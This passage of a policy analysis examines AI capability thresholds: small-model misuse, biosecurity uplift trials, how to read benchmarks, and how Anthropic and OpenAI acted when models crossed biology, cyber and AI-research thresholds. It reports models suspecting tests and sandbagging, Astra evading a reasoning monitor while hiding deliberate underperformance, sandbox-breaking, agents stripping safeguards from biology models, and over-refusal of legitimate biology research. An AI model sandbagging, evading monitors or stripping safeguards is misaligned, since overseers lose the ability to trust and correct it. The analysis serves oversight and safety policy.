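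### Harms that need only everyday skills

Small models are already well suited to some kinds of harm. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Based on data from more than 5,000 open models, Puri found that the size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated how much computing power an attacker would need for disinformation, targeted email scams, cloned voices and fake images, basing the scale of each campaign on a real case. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for the most demanding version of any of these campaigns.

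Puri did not run the campaigns and accepts that nobody has fully proved that models of this size could carry them out. But the paper cites experiments with people that make it plausible. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model was more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people recognised fake faces only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

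For these harms, a model's usefulness is almost impossible to separate from its danger. The script for a fraudulent phone call can look much like the script for an honest sales call. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Persuasive writing is much closer to a general tendency. A threshold strict enough to cover every model that could help a scammer would therefore include nearly all useful models.

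A lower compute threshold would not solve the problem either. Puri found that ordinary business and academic jobs, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, used more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns. This supports Karnofsky's view that fraud is a poor subject for a tripwire, but it doesn't show that small models can help with weapons.

The evidence is more worrying for some fast, cheap models that companies run on their own servers. According to TokenFeed's *OpenAI's fastest model is now a biosecurity concern*, GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of its fast everyday models that OpenAI classed as High for biology and chemistry. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes a 2025 experiment with a real laboratory robot, for which SecureBio chose o4-mini, another of OpenAI's cheaper models, partly because it scored high on a biology test. OpenAI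 has not disclosed the size of either model, and both may be much too large for a laptop, but an everyday product can clearly reach a weapons threshold.

### Small scientific models

A specialised model can be hazardous without being useful for everyday work. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company, reported on a program they normally used to design medicines while avoiding toxic molecules. When they set it to search for toxic molecules instead, it proposed about 40,000 in under six hours. These included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the program predicted would be at least as toxic.

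The researchers made none of these molecules, and the toxicity of the new ones was only predicted. An attacker would still have had to work out how to make a molecule, obtain the ingredients, survive making it and deliver it. People had also made chemical weapons for decades without such a program. The experiment showed that a specialised model's size is a poor guide to its hazard, but it did not show that the program could help someone synthesise a weapon.

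Specialised models have improved since then. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes RFdiffusion3, a protein-design tool that the University of Washington released as open source in December 2025. The tool does work that previously required several specialised models, and runs about ten times faster than its predecessor. Such tools help researchers develop medicines, and using one well normally takes expertise.

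General-purpose models may reduce the need for that expertise. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents can help people remove the safeguards from open biology models and can let experts test many more designs than before. A laptop model with little knowledge of biology might still be able to install and operate a more knowledgeable one. Testing either model alone would miss what they can do together.

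Filtering may be less reliable for these models too. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left the genomes of certain viruses out of its training data. The 2026 paper on protein models cites evidence that fine-tuning Evo 2 on such genomes can restore some of the dangerous ability. Wei and twelve co-authors (2025) proposed BioRiskEval, a set of tests that measure how well such filtering holds up against an attacker.

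### What would settle the question

The most informative experiment would use a laptop model as good as the best on the market. A developer would train two versions, one on filtered data and one on the full, unfiltered data. Independent testers would remove both versions' refusals, fine-tune them with a fixed budget, and give them a search engine and the leading biology tools. They would compare the two on everyday jobs and on troubleshooting safe laboratory tasks about as hard as weapons work. A novice with only the search engine would provide the baseline.

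If neither copy helped much more than the search engine did, small size would be enough protection for now, and a threshold could exempt laptop models until the next generation. If only the unfiltered copy helped, a threshold could still exempt small models whose developers filtered the data thoroughly. If both copies helped, filtering would not be enough, and protection would have to come from measures outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

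The answer would also depend on the attacker's budget. Karnofsky imagined an attacker with $50,000, while OpenAI assumed one with at least $1 million for computing alone. A filtered model might resist the first attacker but not the second. But if the weights are open, the richer attacker could publish the altered model, and the poorer one could download it for free. So testers should match the budget of the best-funded group likely to share its results, even if the threshold is meant to stop novices.

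## Whether test scores show that a model would help someone make a weapon

A weapons threshold is useful only if a test can show when a model has reached it, and the available tests have given conflicting results. Leading AI models have outscored experts on written virology questions since early 2025. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI finished the work no more often than novices who had only the internet.

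Developers rely on four main kinds of evidence, listed here from the cheapest to the most realistic:

- knowledge tests, usually with multiple-choice questions;
- troubleshooting tests, which ask why an experiment went wrong and how to fix it;
- planning exercises, in which people write a plan or a laboratory method and experts grade it;
- laboratory trials, in which people attempt harmless stand-in tasks.

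A model's own score does not measure uplift. For that, researchers have to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't.

### Knowledge and troubleshooting tests

Models already score near the maximum on many knowledge questions, but *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that this OpenAI model outscored all previously tested models on three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks.

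The best-known troubleshooting test is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of it, while the latest models in May 2026 scored 55 to 61 per cent.

The scoring makes the experts look worse than they are. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every correct one. If errors are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 74 per cent of the time will get a five-statement question right only 22 per cent of the time (0.74^5). A score of 56 per cent would require about 89 per cent accuracy on each statement. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues. The models' lead is real, but a virologist with a week and help from laboratory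 colleagues would do much better than 22 per cent.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used tests like these to measure uplift. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long computing task each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). People with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

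This is strong evidence that AI helps novices answer hard biology questions. But models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices asked poor questions or rejected good answers. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored only 28 per cent. All the tasks took place at a computer, so the study could not show whether anyone could carry out the laboratory work.

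### Planning exercises

In 2024, researchers at RAND asked 36 people, including experts, students and novices, to plan a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Plans made with one model scored slightly higher than the internet-only plans and those made with the other scored slightly lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which refused some requests, so the study tested the refusals as well as the models' knowledge.

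A year later, another RAND publication reached the more worrying conclusion that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) based this argument on examples of what models could do, and did not compare people with and without AI.

Anthropic now runs such exercises using versions of its models with their refusals removed. The table shows its main trials from 2026. The November figures come from the Mythos 5.2 system card, the safety report that accompanied the model, as quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

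| Trial | Participants with the model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, Mythos Preview: a written method for recovering a virus (Anthropic) | 12 biologists with doctorates | 6 with the internet only, 10 with the older Opus 4.6 | 4.3 critical errors on average, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |
| June, Mythos 5: a catastrophic biological scenario (Anthropic) | Five teams of three | No group without the model reported | Moderate to high uplift by the teams' own account, but every plan had critical gaps |
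| June, Mythos 5: a new chemical agent (Anthropic) | 7 chemists with doctorates | 3 with the internet only | Moderate uplift, but obstacles to scaling up remained |
| June, Mythos 5: protecting a crop from disease (Anthropic) | Three pairs with a general biologist | Three pairs with a specialist, also using the model | Two of the general pairs beat every specialist pair |
| November, Mythos 5.2: a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria (thezvi) | 16 people | Graders' estimates of the work without AI | No report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |

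In the April trial, graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Reducing the average from 6.6 errors to 4.3 therefore didn't produce a workable method, but it may still be a sign of progress that a simple pass mark would not show. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat an average below 1.8 as notable.

The groups were too small to show gradual progress reliably. People using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, one fewer than people using the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours, so the difference could come from the schedule or from chance.

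The crop exercise was Anthropic's strongest evidence in June that a model could replace rare expertise. General biologists took the top two places, but this would happen by chance one time in five if all six pairs were equally good. Every pair used Mythos 5, so the exercise could not show that the specialists would have won without it. Graders estimated that each pair did 40 to 95 working days of work in 16 hours, which is a large saving even if the estimate is several times too high.

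### The randomised laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran it between June and August 2025. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants at most or covered only short tasks. This one had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Active Site randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual misuse filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

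The participants worked for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Nobody gave them a method or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

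The trial was too small because the work was harder than the researchers and outside forecasters had expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and the forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

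AI appeared to help more on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI from mid-2025 most likely helped novices a little, and it probably did not triple their chances.

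### Why high scores did not become laboratory success

Experts write exam questions, and they know which details matter and use the right technical terms. A novice whose cells are dying may not know what to ask, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment.

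A later analysis by SecureBio and RAND weakens a conclusion many people drew from the result, that tacit knowledge (the skill people gain only through practice) protects society from novices. The analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), re-examines the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right materials before any hands-on work. The original paper counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (about 21 per cent) succeeded, so clumsy laboratory work seemed to have stopped most of the others.

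But many participants had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41 per cent. Sixty people in the AI group had requested materials, so correct advice for all of them might have produced about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right approach despite bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, wrong answers from the models seem to explain much of the failure.

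Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly written questions. Both changes should help novices more than experts. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn against relying on a lack of laboratory experience to prevent misuse, because the simplest kinds need only basic skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult, but very few in either group completed the whole sequence.

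Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less with experiments than with desk work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* has since introduced a test for part of this gap, with 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments. The data include the ambiguous images and conflicting observations that published papers usually leave out.

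The gap between written scores and laboratory results has therefore probably narrowed since 2025. Its current size is unknown because nobody appears to have published a repeat of the novice trial with the newest models.

### How tests miss or exaggerate an ability

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Zhang and colleagues gave a model zero whenever it refused to answer certain long tasks, although someone else might get round the refusal. In the novice trial, participants had four hours of training in using AI and could not study at home, whereas an attacker could practise for months. The cyber tests showed that too small a token budget can also hide ability.

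Marking schemes can also understate a model's ability. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long virology task, just below the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable, while the earlier Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned marks. It did not think Mythos 5 was less capable than Mythos Preview.

Other features of a test can make a model look more dangerous than it is. A written question describes a problem clearly and has a known answer, while a real failure may have several causes. Some of the questions that Zhang and colleagues used were available online. In a planning exercise, graders don't build the design to see whether it works, and a confident, well-written plan may impress them too much.

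Realistic laboratory trials also leave out some of the difficulties an attacker would face. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. This made success easier for both groups, so the results overstate how often novices would succeed in the real world. The effect on measured uplift is less clear, because if AI helps people obtain equipment and organise a project, the trial missed some of its value to an attacker.

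Models also increasingly recognise tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 say they suspect they are being tested so often that Anthropic finds their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that recognises a test of dangerous knowledge may withhold information, which researchers call sandbagging. Even the version of Mythos 5 without refusals showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small share of biology tasks, though Anthropic does not think this changed its conclusions. Another advantage of laboratory trials is that weeks of ordinary questions from a novice are probably harder to recognise as a test than a set of exam questions.

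### Ruling danger in and ruling it out

Many test results don't let a developer rule a danger in or out, because they show neither that the model has the dangerous ability nor that it lacks it.

| Result | What a developer can conclude |
|---|---|
| The model fails basic written questions despite good elicitation | It probably lacks the ability |
| The model outscores experts on written questions | It has relevant knowledge, but may not be able to guide a novice |
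| A small laboratory trial finds no significant effect | A very large effect is unlikely, but a dangerous one is still possible |
| Novices in a large laboratory trial succeed far more often with the model | It can provide dangerous help, if the tasks resemble weapons work closely enough |

The novice trial belongs in the third row. Its 4 successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of about 1 to 13 per cent. Karnofsky's illustrative threshold was a 10 per cent chance of success, so the trial would not rule out that the threshold had been crossed, even if the tasks had matched weapons work perfectly.

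Until recently, developers could use written tests to rule out danger, because models did worse than experts. A commentary by one of the trial's authors, published by METR (2026), points out that this no longer works because models now beat experts on most of the tests. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence, since one evaluation is unlikely to settle the matter, but it has not said what combination would be enough.

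If duties begin only once someone has shown that a model is dangerous, they will usually begin too late. A team of four took more than a year to prepare and run the novice trial, and companies launched four new leading models while it was under way. A company also has little reason to test thoroughly if a weak test leaves it free to release the model. If duties instead begin when a company cannot rule out danger, it has a reason to run a better test, which might show that the safeguards are unnecessary.

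The drawback is that every new leading model may now face the duties, whether or not it is dangerous. Anthropic has already moved in this direction, saying it would treat Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic training make known weapons unless it found compelling evidence to the contrary. The burden falls partly on legitimate researchers, because the public version of the latest model, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks. Better filters can reduce that burden. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the newer model's safeguards just as robust.

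Anthropic did not apply the same default to its higher threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 concludes "with some uncertainty" that the model does not reach the threshold. In a comment on the later Mythos 5.2, thezvi agrees with the decision not to declare the threshold crossed but asks what result would have led Anthropic to do so. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell whether the evidence came close.

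The more a duty costs, the more evidence of danger should be required before imposing it. A duty is worth imposing when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds the cost of the duty divided by the harm it would prevent if the model were dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of expected harm a year. Filters that cost $50 million a year and stop 90 per cent of that harm are worth having if the chance of danger is above about 0.6 per cent. Withholding the model would prevent all the harm but cost $3 billion a year, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 30 per cent. Filters and customer checks are therefore justified when tests can't rule out danger, but a long halt needs stronger evidence.

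METR's commentary accepts that a company could run a model on its own servers between trials and tighten the safeguards if the next trial finds a problem. The company can't tighten them once the weights are public, so a developer should have to rule out the danger before releasing the weights of a highly capable model.

### The study that would settle most

The most useful next study would repeat the novice trial with the newest models and many more people. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeed without AI, a trial needs about 350 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting that AI doubles that rate. Participants should practise with AI for weeks beforehand, complete one harmless project from start to finish, and have a reason to succeed. A third group could work with someone skilled at using AI, which would show how much of a poor result came from participants failing to draw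 out what the model can do.

The METR commentary suggests trials every six months and estimates that the first would cost $1.9 million, much of it for setting up the study rather than adding participants. It describes a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab might be able to host such trials. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies would have an interest in the results, so people independent of them should choose the tasks and assess the samples.

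A separate trial should test experienced biologists, who can spot bad advice and may gain more from a good model. This trial would be harder to design, since researchers would have to define success on tasks nobody has done before, and it would need closer oversight.

The organisers should say before either trial begins which results would start or end a developer's duties. If 350 novices used the newest model and 23 succeeded, the upper end of the 95 per cent range for the success rate would be just under 10 per cent. That would rule out the model reaching Karnofsky's illustrative threshold for people and tasks like these. If 75 succeeded, the success rate would be about 21 per cent, and the developer could no longer describe its safeguards as merely precautionary.

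## What developers did when their models reached a threshold

Since 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI have applied their biological safeguards without waiting for trials that large. They had not shown that the models were dangerous, but they could no longer rule out the danger. Their models have since reached thresholds for cyberattacks and AI research, where the duties are more burdensome. But companies also respond to accidents, governments and competitors, so safeguards added after a model crosses a threshold are not always added because it did.

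### Biology

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 filters and security, which it had never applied to a model before. Unlike with every earlier model, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3, the lower of its two weapons thresholds, though it had not established that the model had done so. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard so that the protections no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights.

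OpenAI began preparing for its own High threshold in June. In July it released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High for biology, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Neither company withheld its model, so the thresholds affected only the conditions of release.

More than a year later, OpenAI still calls its High rating a precaution. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra's results on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, each with an indicative threshold. For three tests, the threshold is roughly the score that only a fifth of human experts beat. For the tacit knowledge test, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

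| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI uses the last column so that refusals don't mask a model's capabilities. Astra passes three of the four thresholds on those scores and two on its raw scores. OpenAI thinks the tests on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols may be saturated and is considering retiring them. Astra would then pass one of the two remaining tests. The rating therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's willingness to act under uncertainty, and the company says laboratory studies could still change its mind.

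OpenAI also changed its tests for the upper biological threshold, Critical, while it was assessing Astra. It retired two of its three tests and added three based on unpublished experimental data. Astra fell short on all four of the tests now in use. OpenAI chose the new pass marks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary. Astra also fell far short on the two retired tests, so retiring them did not keep it below the threshold. One of the retired tests was flawed because a label containing "single_true" revealed to some versions of the model how many correct answers to look for.

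Outside observers have doubted the process more than most of the individual ratings. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (February 2026), thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, but thought the company's method of assigning safety levels was breaking down and would not reliably assign Opus 5 the right one.

### Two similar models in April 2026

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber operations in February 2026, so it already had safeguards to build on when GPT-5.5 triggered the same duties in April. Those duties included protecting against harmful actions by the model itself whenever staff used it at scale within the company. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found GPT-5.5 about as capable of cyberattacks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack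 tests*.

Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross. Anterola and colleagues recount that an earlier version of its policy said automating sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but that neither the threshold nor the safeguards were clear yet. Version 3.0 removed the category in February without defining either. Anthropic kept testing for cyber ability, but no result would have obliged it to do anything.

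Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview even though it had no formal threshold, so a company can evidently hold back a powerful model without one. Anthropic was also stricter on access than the competitor that had a threshold. But because the restriction was discretionary, Anthropic could have lifted it at any time without breaking its policy, and outsiders had no stated standard for judging either decision.

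Governments can also impose limits unrelated to a company's thresholds. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was below the Critical cyber threshold, but thezvi reported in *GPT-5.6* that at first only users approved by the White House could use it. Astra, which is above that threshold, was later released much more widely.

### OpenAI's Astra

The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 showed that a threshold can work as intended and still fail to prevent harm. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already rated High for cyber operations. But OpenAI had not extended its monitoring to every training and evaluation run in which models used tools. According to Fortune (2026), the company learned of the break-in a week later. OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time, which it had not applied to its own experiments, would have prevented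 the break-in.

OpenAI was assessing Astra in the same weeks as the break-in, though Astra was not involved in it. The table groups OpenAI's actions by the reasons the company gave.

| When | What OpenAI did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some training of its newest models, including Astra, for two weeks | To secure its training systems |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all its use of tools | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical |
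| 18 August | Kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | To test its safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour |
| 28 August | Restarted a large run for future versions of Astra | The new requirements were in place |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical | Further tests, including attacks on real software |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with limits on advanced cyber work | It judged the safeguards sufficient |

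OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the accident, although the pause is the action that looks most like a response to a threshold. The restrictions of 7 August are better evidence that a threshold affected what the company did. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

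These measures required a lot of computing power and delayed some research. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models. If an alert suggested that a model had crossed an important security boundary, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A significant number of research jobs were still waiting for approval in mid-August.

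#### Whether Astra was really Critical

A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance. To test this, OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. Experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

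Tests by an outside company, Irregular, gave less clear-cut results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have kept Astra at High by arguing that one browser and one operating system were not "many" systems. It chose the stricter reading, although that brought heavier duties and unwelcome publicity.

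AISI's later results support that choice. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor released in November, had succeeded in all 12 attempts. If the attempts were independent, its true success rate on this network is at least 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The original Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The test therefore separated the models at the same point as OpenAI's ratings.

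Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for the original. It also lists reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router settings made internal systems easier to reach than AISI had intended. A company with an alert security team would be harder to attack, but an attacker with better tools or a bigger budget might do better than the models did alone.

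#### What the duty required

The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but did not define those safeguards. OpenAI worked them out in August, while it continued the Astra training that met its new rules. Whether this complied with the framework depends on when the safeguards counted as "specified", and OpenAI alone decided that. A stricter company might have stopped all work on Astra on 7 August. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet found the model to be Critical, and that a complete halt would have delayed the tests needed to find out.

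OpenAI released Astra to the public 27 days after the first warning and two days after confirming the rating. Its framework allowed the release of a Critical model if safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently. In December 2025, however, Axios had described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly, and many readers probably understood it that way. The original framework from OpenAI (2023) might also have permitted Astra's release. It sounded stricter because it allowed release only at "medium" risk or below, but it scored that risk after safeguards.

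OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cyber work, and planned a larger programme for defenders. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI also began monitoring for signs that Astra was acting without authorisation when outside customers used it with tools.

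However, one safeguard, monitoring a model's written reasoning, was becoming weaker. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the written reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect a model that was secretly underperforming, though it had no evidence that Astra did this without being told to. AISI did not have time to finish testing how well Astra could evade monitoring in longer tasks before OpenAI released the model.

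Another weakness, shown by Astra's successors, is that OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, so further gains in cyber ability trigger no new duty once a model is rated Critical. OpenAI gave that rating in November to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, and initially released it only to selected security partners and defenders, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. GPT-6.2 Astra is also rated Critical. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi suggests that OpenAI may need a higher level.

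### AI research

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released after rating it High for AI self-improvement. Besides the strong security the framework requires at that level, OpenAI added monitoring and checks on the model's behaviour, which thezvi thought worthwhile but probably inadequate if the danger became serious. OpenAI has held back at least one other model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, but OpenAI did not tie that decision to a particular threshold.

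Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns the company's overall pace as well as individual models. One way to meet it is to "observe or expect" a doubling of the usual pace. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, so that hiring more staff or buying more chips would not be enough, and even faster progress must look likely to follow. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how Anthropic's position changed:

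- In August its public risk report said that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two.
- On 26 October its prospectus for investors warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.
- On 9 November it said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.
- On 10 November an amended prospectus said that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

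The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's whole research programme. The August statement is harder to defend. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. When an estimate is that close to the threshold, a small change in method can change whether the duties apply.

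In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence from the public version, including forecasts for future models, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic based its decision on expectations, so outsiders who read the conclusion cannot check the forecasts behind it.

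A threshold based on expectations avoids the weakness of a lagging indicator, but this one imposed modest duties, mainly logging, security work and tests of the models' behaviour. It required a delay only in narrow circumstances that depend on competitors. On 10 November Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

Twenty days later Amodei announced the six-week training delay. Anthropic would also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and would pause the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The timing suggests a connection with the threshold, but the delay went beyond what the policy clearly required.

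The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days by giving up about six weeks of pretraining. The estimate leaves out any progress Anthropic makes on security and alignment in those six weeks, which was the purpose of the delay. The 14-day wait affects research more directly, but it is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require.

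### Costly action or moving definitions

These cases support two different accounts of what thresholds do. In the first, thresholds led companies to take real action to their own disadvantage. OpenAI restricted Astra within a day of concluding that it might be Critical, then gave it that rating on evidence it could have disputed. It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, although outsiders could not easily have proved that it should. Companies that treated thresholds purely as public relations would have had little reason to do any of this.

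On the second account, companies rewrite the definitions and duties as their models get close to the thresholds. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. A critic quoted by Fortune welcomed the update overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI began rewriting the framework again in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before it had to meet it. It also dropped its cyber category shortly before it announced Mythos Preview, and in the same revision gave up its general commitment to pause.

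Rewriting a rule does not always weaken it. OpenAI judged Astra by its April 2025 definition of Critical, so it did not change the definition to avoid reaching that threshold. Its changes since August have mostly added safeguards during training, which the older text covered poorly. OpenAI said the changes were not solely a response to the break-in. But a company that writes its duties only after the model arrives can choose duties that fit its schedule, even if they are strict.

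The first account better fits OpenAI's handling of Astra, although an accident caused some of the most visible restraint. The second better fits the changes to Anthropic's written commitments, although Anthropic has also restrained itself in ways its policy did not require. Anthropic's announcement that it had met the research threshold is hard to count as evidence for either account. Zinner found it only in the prospectus, not on the company's news or policy pages, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to tell investors about such things regardless of its safety policy.

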